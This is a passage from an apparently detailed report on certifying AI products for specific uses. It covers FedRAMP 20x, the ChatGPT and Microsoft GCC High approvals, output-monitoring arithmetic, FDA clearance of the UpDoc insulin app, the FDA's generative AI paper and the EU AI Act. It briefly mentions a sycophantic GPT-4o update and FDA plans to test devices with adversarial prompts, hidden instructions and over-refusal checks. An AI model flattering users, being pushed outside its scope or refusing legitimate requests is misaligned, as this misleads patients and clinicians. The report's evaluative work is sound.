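The indicators have few numerical thresholds. One requires only that the provider "persistently" review and audit its logs. The provider sets its own security goals, and in the pilot the assessor checked whether the provider's processes consistently achieved its documented outcome. Very different companies can therefore use the same list, but they also get some of the freedom that Common Criteria suppliers have to decide what evaluators will examine.

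The treatment of changes is the biggest departure from the old process. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts them as follows:

| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary software patches | No notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service, if no new service receives government data | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
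| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects government data in a new way | Give notice 30 business days before starting, and final plans 10 business days before |
| Change of certification class | Moving from Class B to Class C | Undergo a new assessment |

For most changes, then, agencies receive notice but cannot approve or refuse the change beforehand. FedRAMP can require advance approval as part of a corrective action plan, which it imposes on providers that have failed to meet requirements. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) says this approach is meant to reduce the burden on agencies and give them new capabilities sooner, but that providers must still manage changes strictly.

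Treating a new model as an adaptive change makes sense for data security, because the model may run on the same servers with the same access controls and logs. But for the quality of discharge letters, a new model would be the largest change anyone could make, and a hospital could have been using it for two weeks before the notice arrived. The examples also don't address a vendor that retrains a model and keeps its name.

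### The programme in late 2026

According to FedRAMP, twenty-six providers took part in the first pilot, and four of them received the first approvals in July 2025, all at the lowest level. A second pilot extended the process to Moderate, which later became Class C. FedRAMP published permanent rules in June 2026 and then announced in *Propelling Change* (2026) that 20x was open to any provider. The older process will stop accepting new applications in June 2027.

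By 3 November 2026, FedRAMP had given seven services a full certification in Class A, an entry level. One service, from the AI search company Perplexity, had a full certification in Class C, according to Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. Another 12 services had pilot certifications in Class B and 14 in Class C, and nearly 100 products had begun the process. Class D, for the most sensitive data, had not opened. As of July, FedRAMP planned to pilot it in late 2026.

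These figures measure speed and participation. They don't show whether agencies suffer fewer breaches with 20x services than with services approved the old way, and the full process is too new for anyone to know.

### What FedRAMP assessed when it approved ChatGPT

In August 2025, FedRAMP set up a priority track for AI services "designed for routine and repeated use by federal workers". To qualify, a service had to:

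- offer features that large organisations need, such as single sign-on and control over what each user can do;
- keep customers' data separate and protected;
- show demand from at least five large agencies, or have a recommendation from the council of agencies' chief information officers;
- be available through GSA's main purchasing scheme;
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

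ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list, in September 2025. OpenAI planned to complete the lowest level by early November, but a government shutdown intervened. In a letter FedRAMP published in December, its director, Pete Waterman, expected the first three priority services to finish in January. On 27 April 2026, nearly eight months after ChatGPT joined the list, OpenAI (2026) announced Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which developers use to build products on OpenAI's models. In November, Will still counted it among the pilot certifications.

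When FedRAMP published Waterman's letter, it added that it would act as the assessor for the three priority services, which it had never done before. This avoided the conflict of interest that arises when a provider pays its assessor but created another, because FedRAMP would be judging its own assessment while the White House expected agencies to adopt such tools rapidly. The 2026 rules still allow direct assessment by FedRAMP but call it "extremely rare".

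FedRAMP did not set out to assess the model's behaviour. Its current indicators cover ten areas of how the provider runs and protects the service, including staff training, access control, incident response, backups and suppliers. None requires the model's answers to be accurate or its refusals to be reliable. OpenAI's approval used an earlier list, which, according to FedRAMP, also had ten indicators about following FedRAMP's own procedures. A provider could include tests of model behaviour among the automated checks it runs on each change, but the indicators don't require it to.

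FedRAMP also did not assess whether ChatGPT was fit for any particular use. "Routine and repeated use by federal workers" describes who uses the product and how often, but not what for. Waterman wrote that agencies need the right information to assess "their particular use cases". OpenAI's announcement mentions uses such as permits, public health analysis and software development, and says each is subject to the agency's own policies and authorization decisions.

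The approval isn't tied to one model either. In April the service offered GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, a help page, now lists all the flagship GPT models that OpenAI sells to commercial developers. Agencies therefore avoid being stuck with an old certified model, but only because the certificate doesn't cover what any model does.

In May 2026, FedRAMP began calling its approvals certifications instead of authorizations. The new name is more accurate, because each agency still has to authorize the service for its own purposes. If a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs built a letter tool on OpenAI's approved service, it could reuse the evidence that OpenAI protects patients' data, but it would have to produce its own evidence that the letters were safe.

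### The Microsoft approval

That division of work assumes agencies can do their share and that FedRAMP will refuse a service when the evidence is poor. In March 2026, the news organisation ProPublica described a case in which both assumptions appear to have failed. The case involved GCC High, a set of Microsoft office services for sensitive government data.

The Justice Department authorized GCC High in early 2020, and FedRAMP began its own review that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. Over three years they spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, but they never got the diagrams they wanted. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023. A new director restarted it in 2024 with a different team, which looked at other evidence instead of the diagrams. That team finished reviewing only two of the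 many services in the package and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a written warning about unknown risks. An internal summary explained that refusing would affect several agencies already using the product. Agencies could adopt it during the review, so refusing authorization became harder as the review went on.

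Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation", had fixed problems where possible and had since met FedRAMP's conditions. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, said there was no standard for the diagrams, so something was always missing. A former reviewer said that two assessors Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP they could not get the information they needed. Coalfire did not respond to questions. Kratos said it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and that Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams.

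ProPublica also reported that FedRAMP had about two dozen employees left and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Former staff called the programme little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that reforms since 2020 had strengthened its oversight, and that paying assessors in this way creates no inherent conflict for professional auditors. It also said FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. According to ProPublica, agencies often lack the staff to make that decision.

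GCC High went through the old process, so the case is not evidence that 20x checks are weak. Automated checks might have revealed the gaps earlier. But by late 2024 the reviewers had already found serious problems, and more evidence would not have made it easier to refuse. FedRAMP has since shown that it will enforce some obligations. It tests providers every quarter and says that those that don't answer its messages lose their certification. Withdrawing a chatbot that thousands of officials use every day would be much harder. FedRAMP, quoted by Will, says that agencies already use the pilot services widely, though it lacks the data to show this. It would therefore struggle to work out whom a suspension would affect.

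### Continuous approval at the Pentagon and in research

The Defense Department has a related scheme, set out in its 2022 memorandum *Continuous Authorization To Operate*, that lets a software team release new versions without seeking a fresh authorization each time. The team must monitor its security controls continuously, be able to respond to attacks in real time, and build its software with an approved set of tools and practices. The approval depends heavily on how the team works because officials cannot inspect every release in advance. A reliable way of building software is good evidence that a release contains no known security flaw, but it is weaker evidence about how a new language model will behave, since even the model's developers may not be able to predict that.

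Researchers had proposed continuous certification of cloud services before either programme. In *Trust is Good, Control is Better* (2018), Sebastian Lins, Stephan Schneider and Ali Sunyaev argued that certificates valid for several years become unreliable because cloud services keep changing. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed practitioners and held workshops, then designed a system to let an outside auditor continuously check selected requirements. They found that most existing monitoring methods were unsuitable because these were not designed for an independent auditor.

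AI products have the same problem. Epic or OpenAI could run excellent checks on the letter tool every night, but they would also be choosing the checks and producing the results. FedRAMP addresses this by having an assessor test the provider's checks. A hospital can also run some checks without the supplier, because it holds the patient records and the finished letters.

### Monitoring how a model behaves

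The simplest form of continuous assurance for a model is to repeat a benchmark. The hospital could run the tool every night on the same 300 old records and have a program compare its drug lists with the correct ones. If the number of wrong lists jumped from 3 to 30, staff would know by morning that something had changed, even if nobody had told them about a new model or prompt. Small changes in the rate of a rare error are much harder to detect. If the rate rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, about three-quarters of nightly runs would still show no errors. The test would also miss changes in the patients, because the records stay the same.

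People have to review real outputs to learn about real use. Suppose a product handles 100,000 requests a day and fails on 1 in 10,000 of them, and reviewers read 200 randomly chosen outputs each day. The product fails about 10 times a day, but the reviewers see a failure only once every 50 days on average, by which time there have been about 500. There is a 37% chance that they will have seen none after 50 days, and they need 150 days, or about 1,500 failures, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

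The average number of failures before the first discovery doesn't depend on how often the product fails. If N is the number of outputs a day, n the number reviewed and p the failure rate, then:

days until the first discovery = 1 / (n · p)

failures by then = (N · p) / (n · p) = N / n

Here N / n is 100,000 / 200, or 500. If a product failed ten times as often, reviewers would find the first failure in 5 days instead of 50, but the product would still have failed about 500 times by then. This number falls only if reviewers read a larger share of outputs. If they recognise half of the failures they read, the number doubles to 1,000.

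A drift alarm, which warns staff that performance has changed, should require reviewers to find more than one failure, since a single failure may be bad luck. If the company investigates whenever reviewers find three failures in 30 days, the usual failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would cause a false alarm in about 2% of 30-day periods. If the rate rose to 1 in 1,000, reviewers would take 15 days on average to find the third failure, and by then the product would have failed 1,500 times.

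Reviewers can do much better if software directs them to suspicious outputs. Say an automatic check flags 1,000 outputs a day, and these include 5 of the 10 failures. If reviewers spend 150 of their 200 daily readings on flagged outputs, they will find a failure every day or two. But the other five failures are of a kind that the check doesn't recognise. If reviewers choose their remaining 50 readings at random, they will take 400 days on average to find one of those, and by then 2,000 such failures will have occurred.

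Users can find faults faster than either method. Their complaints helped OpenAI notice the sycophantic GPT-4o update within three days. This works for faults that users can see, but a patient whose letter omits a drug may have no way of knowing.

All this evidence is useful only if someone connects it to the claim behind the approval. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Companies in other industries usually write one before release and seldom update it. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues propose a partly automated system for revising safety cases. It borrows two methods from work on self-driving cars, writing arguments so that software can check their consistency and attaching performance indicators to individual claims. They demonstrate the system on a template for arguing that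 a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks poses an acceptable risk.

For the letter tool, the safety case might include the claim that dangerous omissions rarely reach patients because clinicians read every draft. The hospital could attach an indicator to that claim, such as the share of drafts that clinicians sign within ten seconds. If the share passed 5%, the system would mark the claim, and any conclusion that relied on it, as unsupported. This would have exposed the unread letters of January 2026, which monitoring only the model would have missed, but only if someone had thought to include the claim. Cârlan and colleagues stress that the original argument must be correct, particularly for severe risks, because updating doesn't repair an argument that left out a danger.

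### When approval can rely on later evidence

Continuous assurance is a good way to keep evidence up to date. The hospital could learn nothing about the tool's state in January 2026 from a certificate issued in April 2025. Checks that run every few days can reveal a changed configuration within a week. They also cost little to repeat, so a supplier can change its product without waiting a year for permission.

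Continuous assurance doesn't make up for poorly chosen indicators or an unclear scope. OpenAI could pass every FedRAMP 20x check each week while a new model wrote worse letters, because the checks concern security. Someone would have to define the use before adding an indicator for letters, and FedRAMP leaves that definition to agencies. The initial approval must still settle what the product is for, what counts as failure and who must switch it off. Whoever is responsible for switching it off should also have a fallback ready, such as doctors who can write the letters themselves. Otherwise, suspending the product may become as unattractive as refusing GCC High.

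Whether evidence collected after release can replace some of the testing before it depends on the harm that occurs while that evidence is being collected. The FDA already accepts more uncertainty about some medical devices before sale in return for evidence collected afterwards. At Groningen's volume of 1,065 letters a week, two clinicians who read the same random 50 letters and each spent ten minutes on each letter would need about 17 hours a week between them. On average, about 21 letters with a given fault would go out before they found one. That may be acceptable if the fault is a clumsy summary of the hospital stay. To reduce the number to two for a more serious fault, such as a missing blood thinner, they would have to read about half of all letters, which would take nearly 180 hours a week.

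## How do medical regulators approve language models for a single use?

FedRAMP leaves agencies to decide what they will use an AI service for. Medical regulators can't do this, because the law defines a medical device as a product its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. The stated purpose also helps determine the product's risk class, which runs from I (low) to III (high) in the United States. If the maker later adds a diagnostic claim or lets the software act more independently, regulators may treat that as a new purpose and require a new assessment.

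Whether a product needs the FDA's permission depends on what it is intended to do, not just the technology inside it. The agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", as quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). In 2024 the diabetes company Dexcom added a generative AI feature that gives wellness recommendations to its over-the-counter glucose sensor users. Dexcom said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA, according to MedTech Dive. If a feature built on the same model told patients how much insulin to take, it would need the agency's permission.

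Regulators therefore approve the finished product. A company that builds a device on someone else's foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers build products on) has to show that its own device is safe and effective.

### Where a wellness coach becomes a medical device

In February 2026 the British regulator, the MHRA, held a workshop on intended purpose as part of its AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with manufacturers on how to regulate AI devices. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the delegates' views, which are not MHRA policy. The delegates discussed two products near a legal boundary.

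The first was TORTUS, the note-taking tool that its maker has declared a Class I device. It would probably move to a higher class if it began to support diagnosis or clinical decisions, but nobody has defined when a well-organised note starts to do that. Delegates also worried that clinicians who find the notes reliable may stop checking them.

The second was Nu, an AI health coach from the online healthcare provider Numan. Numan currently offers Nu as a wellness tool and planned to let it explain users' blood test results. Delegates thought Nu would approach the boundary once it interpreted an individual's medical data or claimed to help manage a condition. The current rules don't make clear whether telling users they are anaemic is a diagnosis if telling them they have low iron is not. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is normally lifestyle advice, but delegates felt it could be medical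 advice for someone taking obesity medication.

The delegates gave some weight to phrasing. They thought that software that tells a user "You have this disease" is likely to be a medical device, but that the wording "You may have this disease" does not suggest one. This test is unreliable for a language model, which may phrase the same conclusion either way on different runs. More sensibly, they considered a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" insufficient, and wanted a product's status to depend on what it does and the risks it poses.

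Delegates wanted makers to build in technical limits, for example by restricting answers to predefined uses. They also saw that strict limits could make regulated tools less attractive, and that patients and clinicians could turn to general chatbots instead. To address this, they proposed that unregulated models stop giving medical advice. That would help only if all the popular chatbots complied, and it would take advice away from people who have nowhere better to ask.

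### What the FDA cleared in UpDoc

UpDoc is a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA cleared it in December 2025. In June 2026 the company announced it as the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

The company used the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. UpDoc's comparator was d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator into which patients type their readings. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how UpDoc works:

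1. A clinician sets up a treatment plan in a web portal. The plan includes the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets, the rule for adjusting the dose, and instructions for high readings, low readings and symptoms.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, either by typing them in or by talking or chatting with the "UpDoc Agent". A glucose meter can also send readings directly.
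3. Software in the company's cloud computes the next insulin instruction from the clinician's settings.
4. The app gives the patient the instruction.

The clearance letter and accompanying summary (FDA, 2025) also list several safeguards. A dose can change by no more than 20% at a time unless the clinician sets a different limit. It can increase only once every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

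Neither FDA document mentions a language model. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, infers from the decision summary and a company patent that the model handles the conversation and turns it into structured data, while a conventional algorithm sets the dose. The blood-thinner assistant suggested earlier has almost the same design.

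The design limits the harm from a conversational error but doesn't prevent the error. Suppose a patient on 20 units of insulin reports a reading of 118, the software records 180, and the patient doesn't notice. A typical target range is 80 to 130, so the calculation could wrongly raise the dose. Under the default limit, the new dose would be at most 24 units. Four such errors in a row could double the dose, unless it reached the clinician's maximum first.

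A missed symptom could be worse, because the safety lock never engages if the software doesn't log the symptom. According to the company's summary, UpDoc "does not interpret or diagnose symptoms" and only lets patients log them. But someone who says "I was a bit wobbly this morning" may be describing low blood sugar, and logging that remark as a symptom requires some interpretation.

The published evidence does not show how often such errors occur. The company submitted software tests, cybersecurity tests and usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. The FDA concluded that people could use the app safely, but its summary does not report the number of participants or the error rates. It marks clinical studies "Not applicable", and the company's summary states that "No clinical testing was performed". The clearance did not rest on a clinical trial, although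 HLTH (2026), a trade outlet, described the device as supported by evidence. To show that the app misrecords fewer than 1 in 1,000 readings during conversation, the company would need about 3,000 test readings without an error.

UpDoc is good evidence that a regulator can approve a product containing a language model for one use. The approval is manageable because the model does a small task and ordinary software makes the decision. UpDoc is much weaker evidence that a regulator can approve a model to exercise clinical judgement, since a clinician supplies that judgement in advance. The clearance also identifies the product's version but not the model, so a hospital could not tell from it whether a fault in a particular model release affected the app.

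### Has the FDA authorized generative AI?

Some reports appear to contradict the company's announcement. After the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way". Its source, Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department, wrote that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but not yet one that uses generative AI. The same article quotes UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, praising the FDA's paper.

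The most likely explanation is that the two sides are counting different things. The company counts what its product contains, while the medical function the FDA reviewed is a calculation with fixed rules. The FDA's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), classifies UpDoc as "Calculator, Drug Dose". This explanation is an inference, because Davis Jamison did not discuss UpDoc. If it is correct, the FDA has cleared at least one product whose maker says it contains a language model, but has not authorized a device in which generated output is itself the medical function.

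Companies are developing products of that second kind. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has given breakthrough designation, which speeds up development and review, to tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiologist's report. A pilot called TEMPO exempts some companies from the usual authorization before sale while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, so the model's words are the treatment, with no dose calculator between the model and the patient.

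### How the FDA might assess more capable devices

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency's page for the paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy changes and does not address whether existing law allows the approaches it discusses. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Covington, says formal policy could take months or years. For AI devices in general, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents followed years later.

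The paper begins with a grid for judging risk. One axis measures how independently the product acts, from offering information to acting without supervision. The other measures how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics reports these examples:

| What the product does | Lower on the grid | Higher on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or advises | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust long-acting insulin |
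| Acts by itself | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starts the orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

The FDA would judge an output by its substance. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can direct someone's actions without words such as "should" or "recommend", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. This approach is better than the British delegates' distinction between "have" and "may have", because patients may act on either phrase. The FDA is also considering whether products for patients carry more risk than products for clinicians, since patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. For tools that decide who needs urgent care, it would count unnecessary referrals as well as missed emergencies.

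The grid is still incomplete because, as Covington points out, the FDA does not say how much evidence it would require for each region or how the regions relate to Classes I, II and III. For example, the FDA places advice on long-acting insulin high on the grid, yet it cleared UpDoc's insulin app without a clinical trial. The clinician's rules may justify that decision, but the published grid does not show how much weight the FDA gives such rules.

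For evidence before sale, the agency is considering a "competency-based" approach modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. Testers can't try every question a patient might ask, so they would first run the finished device through benchmarks covering ten elements:

| Group | What testers would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within scope; admitting uncertainty and deferring to clinicians |
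| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering and analysing information; calculating doses and converting units; communicating clearly |
| Generalizability | Giving consistent answers to reworded questions and in long conversations; working equally well for different groups of patients |
| Agentic conduct | Planning safely, noticing when a tool fails, and stopping for human approval before an irreversible step |

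The element on scope is the most relevant to approving models for specific uses. Testers would try to push the device outside its purpose with adversarial prompts, instructions hidden in other text, emotional manipulation and conversations that gradually change subject. A device that refused too many legitimate requests would also fail, so the FDA would measure both kinds of failure, as Lei and colleagues did.

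The device maker would set the methods and pass marks in advance. The judges, whether people or language models, would have to be independent of both the maker and the model developer. The agency also recognises that models may have been trained on public benchmarks.

A second stage, which the FDA calls clinical confirmation, would test the device in more realistic conditions. Innolitics lists five methods in order of increasing rigour:

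- running the device on records of real patients;
- "shadow deployment", in which the device works alongside clinicians but nobody uses its outputs in care;
- conversations with actors trained to play patients;
- having clinicians judge the device's work on real cases;
- a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

Riskier devices would need stronger evaluation methods, and not every device would need a prospective study. Where a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". The choice would affect which devices pass, because a device that matched the median clinician could still miss problems that a panel would catch.

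In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), an expert on device regulation, doubts that the new vocabulary adds much. She argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already do. More fundamentally, she notes that pass marks normally come from a device's design requirements, but the FDA does not discuss how to write those requirements for a product whose outputs vary and whose parts may keep changing.

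The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after sale. This could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for declining performance. Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a device in one group of patients, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics has a commercial interest in easier submissions, but it is right that such a study tests only one version.

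As with the letter tool, the safety of the exchange depends on how much harm failures cause before monitoring finds them. The FDA could use the grid to decide how much uncertainty to accept, allowing more for a device that suggests creams for rashes than for one that orders stroke treatment. The agency may be slow to do this. Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some questions about effectiveness, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to make the exchange.

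### Changes agreed in advance

If the FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan for a cleared device, the maker can make the changes described in the plan without a new submission. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, the tests it will run after each one and the results it will require. Covington dates the first plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorized them. Innolitics compares this to writing software against a set of tests and "getting your tests pre-approved".

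UpDoc's clearance includes a plan with five kinds of change:

- adjusting default settings and clinical definitions;
- adding insulin products;
- extending the dosing options within the cleared logic;
- improving the interface;
- adding new ways to supply the same data.

After any change, the software must pass every test in the plan. The dosing logic must remain deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly.

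None of the five covers replacing a language model. The plan also classes new languages, such as Spanish or Mandarin, as interface improvements, along with icons and layout. That is reasonable for translated buttons, but if patients could also speak to the agent in Mandarin, the model would have to recognise numbers and symptoms in a language that the original usability studies may not have covered.

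The clearance letter requires a new submission for any change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company makes the first judgement about whether a change meets that test. It might consider a new conversational model a minor change because the dosing rules stay the same, or a major one because the model supplies the numbers those rules use. Treating the change as major is safer unless the company has tested the new model on patients' reports. A company that judges wrongly and skips a required submission is breaking the law.

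The difficulty grows when the model's vendor makes the change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the FDA wants advice on how device makers should detect and evaluate such changes. The options it is considering range from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA authorization before the change takes effect. Hall Render sees a tension in using change control plans here, because a plan covers changes the maker can describe in advance, but few makers can describe a vendor's next model.

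A plan could still specify the tests that a new model must pass. UpDoc's maker could collect 3,000 reports from patients with known readings and symptoms, and agree with the FDA to adopt a new model only if it recorded every report correctly. The maker would also need a contract that fixed the model's version and guaranteed notice of a replacement. This approach would work fairly well for UpDoc because software can check a recorded number. It would work much less well for a device that gives open-ended advice, because training can change a model's behaviour on questions that nobody planned to retest.

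The FDA has also suggested that a developer such as OpenAI could voluntarily give it a confidential master file on its model, covering training data, known failures in healthcare, safeguards and commitments to give notice of updates. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file without seeing its contents. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that drug regulation has a similar arrangement, in which a gel capsule maker can show its recipe to the FDA without showing it to the drug company.

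The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe. The file's main weakness is that it is voluntary. According to Innolitics, the FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and a developer that earns little from medical devices could decline to provide one.

### Should clinical AI need a licence, like a doctor?

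Some researchers would go further than borrowing the format of doctors' exams and license AI tools for clinical use. Innolitics reports that the FDA's paper cites a licensing framework that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published in the medical journal JAMA in 2026. Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), a reposted article, describes a similar proposal by Eric Bressman, a doctor and researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues.

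The FDA generally asks makers to prove that a product is safe and effective for very specific purposes. Harvard Business Review's *How to regulate generative AI in healthcare* (2024) argued that this approach won't work for generative AI. Doctors' work is also too varied to test completely, so they pass exams, practise under supervision, and face further checks throughout their careers. Some people argue that a similar process could be good enough for software.

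The comparison with licensing is strongest on supervised practice. A hospital could give a new system easy cases first, have clinicians check all of its work, and relax the checks as its record improved. Shadow deployment is an early step of this kind. Renewal would also help, because a licence that expired whenever the model changed would directly address scope drift.

The comparison with doctors is much weaker for exams. A medical exam is informative because people who have one ability tend to have related ones, so a doctor who can explain kidney failure can usually also add up two doses. Language models' abilities are more uneven. Duke's Scout tool summarised complex records but sometimes added up doses wrongly. An examiner would therefore have to test a model on many skills that nobody needs to test in a qualified doctor.

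A model's errors can also reach far more patients than a careless doctor's, because thousands of hospitals can use the same model and get the same error on the same day. Delegates at the British workshop said that an error rate that looks low before release can still affect many patients once a product is widely used. A vendor can also replace a model overnight, whereas a doctor remains recognisably the same practitioner from year to year.

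In the United States, the FDA regulates products, while the states license doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, and expect confusion among regulators. A state medical board can discipline a doctor personally. Suspending a model's licence would protect patients, but any penalty would have to fall on a company or a person.

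The FDA's own proposal avoids some of these problems because it still bases testing on the intended use. The benchmark elements would depend on each device's purpose and risk, so an insulin app would be tested on insulin, not given a general medical exam. The proposal is closer to ordinary device testing, with a broader set of tests, than to a licence to practise.

### What the comments disagreed about

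The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. The American Medical Association called for oversight based on risk, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Commenters disagreed about how to measure risk, what to test and who is responsible.

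The Chamber wants the grid to guide how much evidence a maker collects but not to become a new classification system. It warns that sharp boundaries between categories would lead companies to design products to fit the categories instead of the actual risk, much as seed producers did with European rules on altered crops. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It objects to treating a product as riskier just because patients use it. It argues that an app that collects information for a patient's next appointment poses a different risk from one that recommends an immediate change of medication. That example is persuasive, but it doesn't address the FDA's concern about two products that give the same advice, one to a doctor who can check it and one to a patient who can't.

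The Chamber rejects "competency" as a testing standard because the word implies a general, human-like ability. It wants makers to show how well a device does specific tasks, where it fails and what reduces the risk. This may be close to what the FDA intends, since the agency would also tailor its tests to the intended use. The difference would matter most for a device with a broad purpose, such as answering any question about a patient's treatment, because a list of tasks could leave out much of what patients ask.

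Older disagreements about the law also remain. In January 2025, after an earlier round of consultation, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the FDA already had enough powers, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its approval routes (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). Lenz thinks the proposed testing before sale fits within existing processes, but the ideas for monitoring after sale may need new powers.

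Hospitals and doctors have a direct interest in who does that monitoring. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is convincing for faults in the model, since a hospital can't inspect or repair it. Hospitals would still have to watch for changes among their own patients and staff. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but "that's not always happening". She said hospitals should vet the tools too.

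## Should approval attach to the model, the company or the user instead?

Hospitals and device makers disagree about who should monitor an AI product partly because different organisations control different parts of it. The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to developers of general-purpose models, suppliers of systems built on them, and organisations that use those systems. Because the Act regulates both uses and models, it can show what approval by use leaves out.

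### How the AI Act regulates uses and models

Apart from its outright bans, the Act's strictest rules for systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons:

- It is a product that EU safety law already covers, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside assessment. Many medical devices are in this group.
- Its intended purpose is on a list in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives software that sorts CVs as an example.

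The same model can therefore be part of both a high-risk hiring tool and a recipe app that is not high-risk. The Groningen letter tool probably isn't high-risk either, because the hospital's team classed it as outside the device rules and drafting letters is not on the list.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider, meaning the company that supplies a high-risk system, must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works, make human oversight possible, and ensure that it is accurate and secure. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment before selling it. For hiring tools, the provider can do this assessment itself, so the result is what ISO calls a declaration, not a certificate.

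Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have duties that apply however people use the models. The European Commission's published answers say that developers must document the model for regulators and tell the companies that build on it what it can and can't do. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test the models against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

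The rules for models took effect first, on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules in an amendment that took effect in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for products under safety law, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

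### When someone changes the product or its purpose

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* sets out three ways a company can become the provider of a high-risk system it didn't build. The company can put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer responsible for that system, but it normally has to supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. It doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

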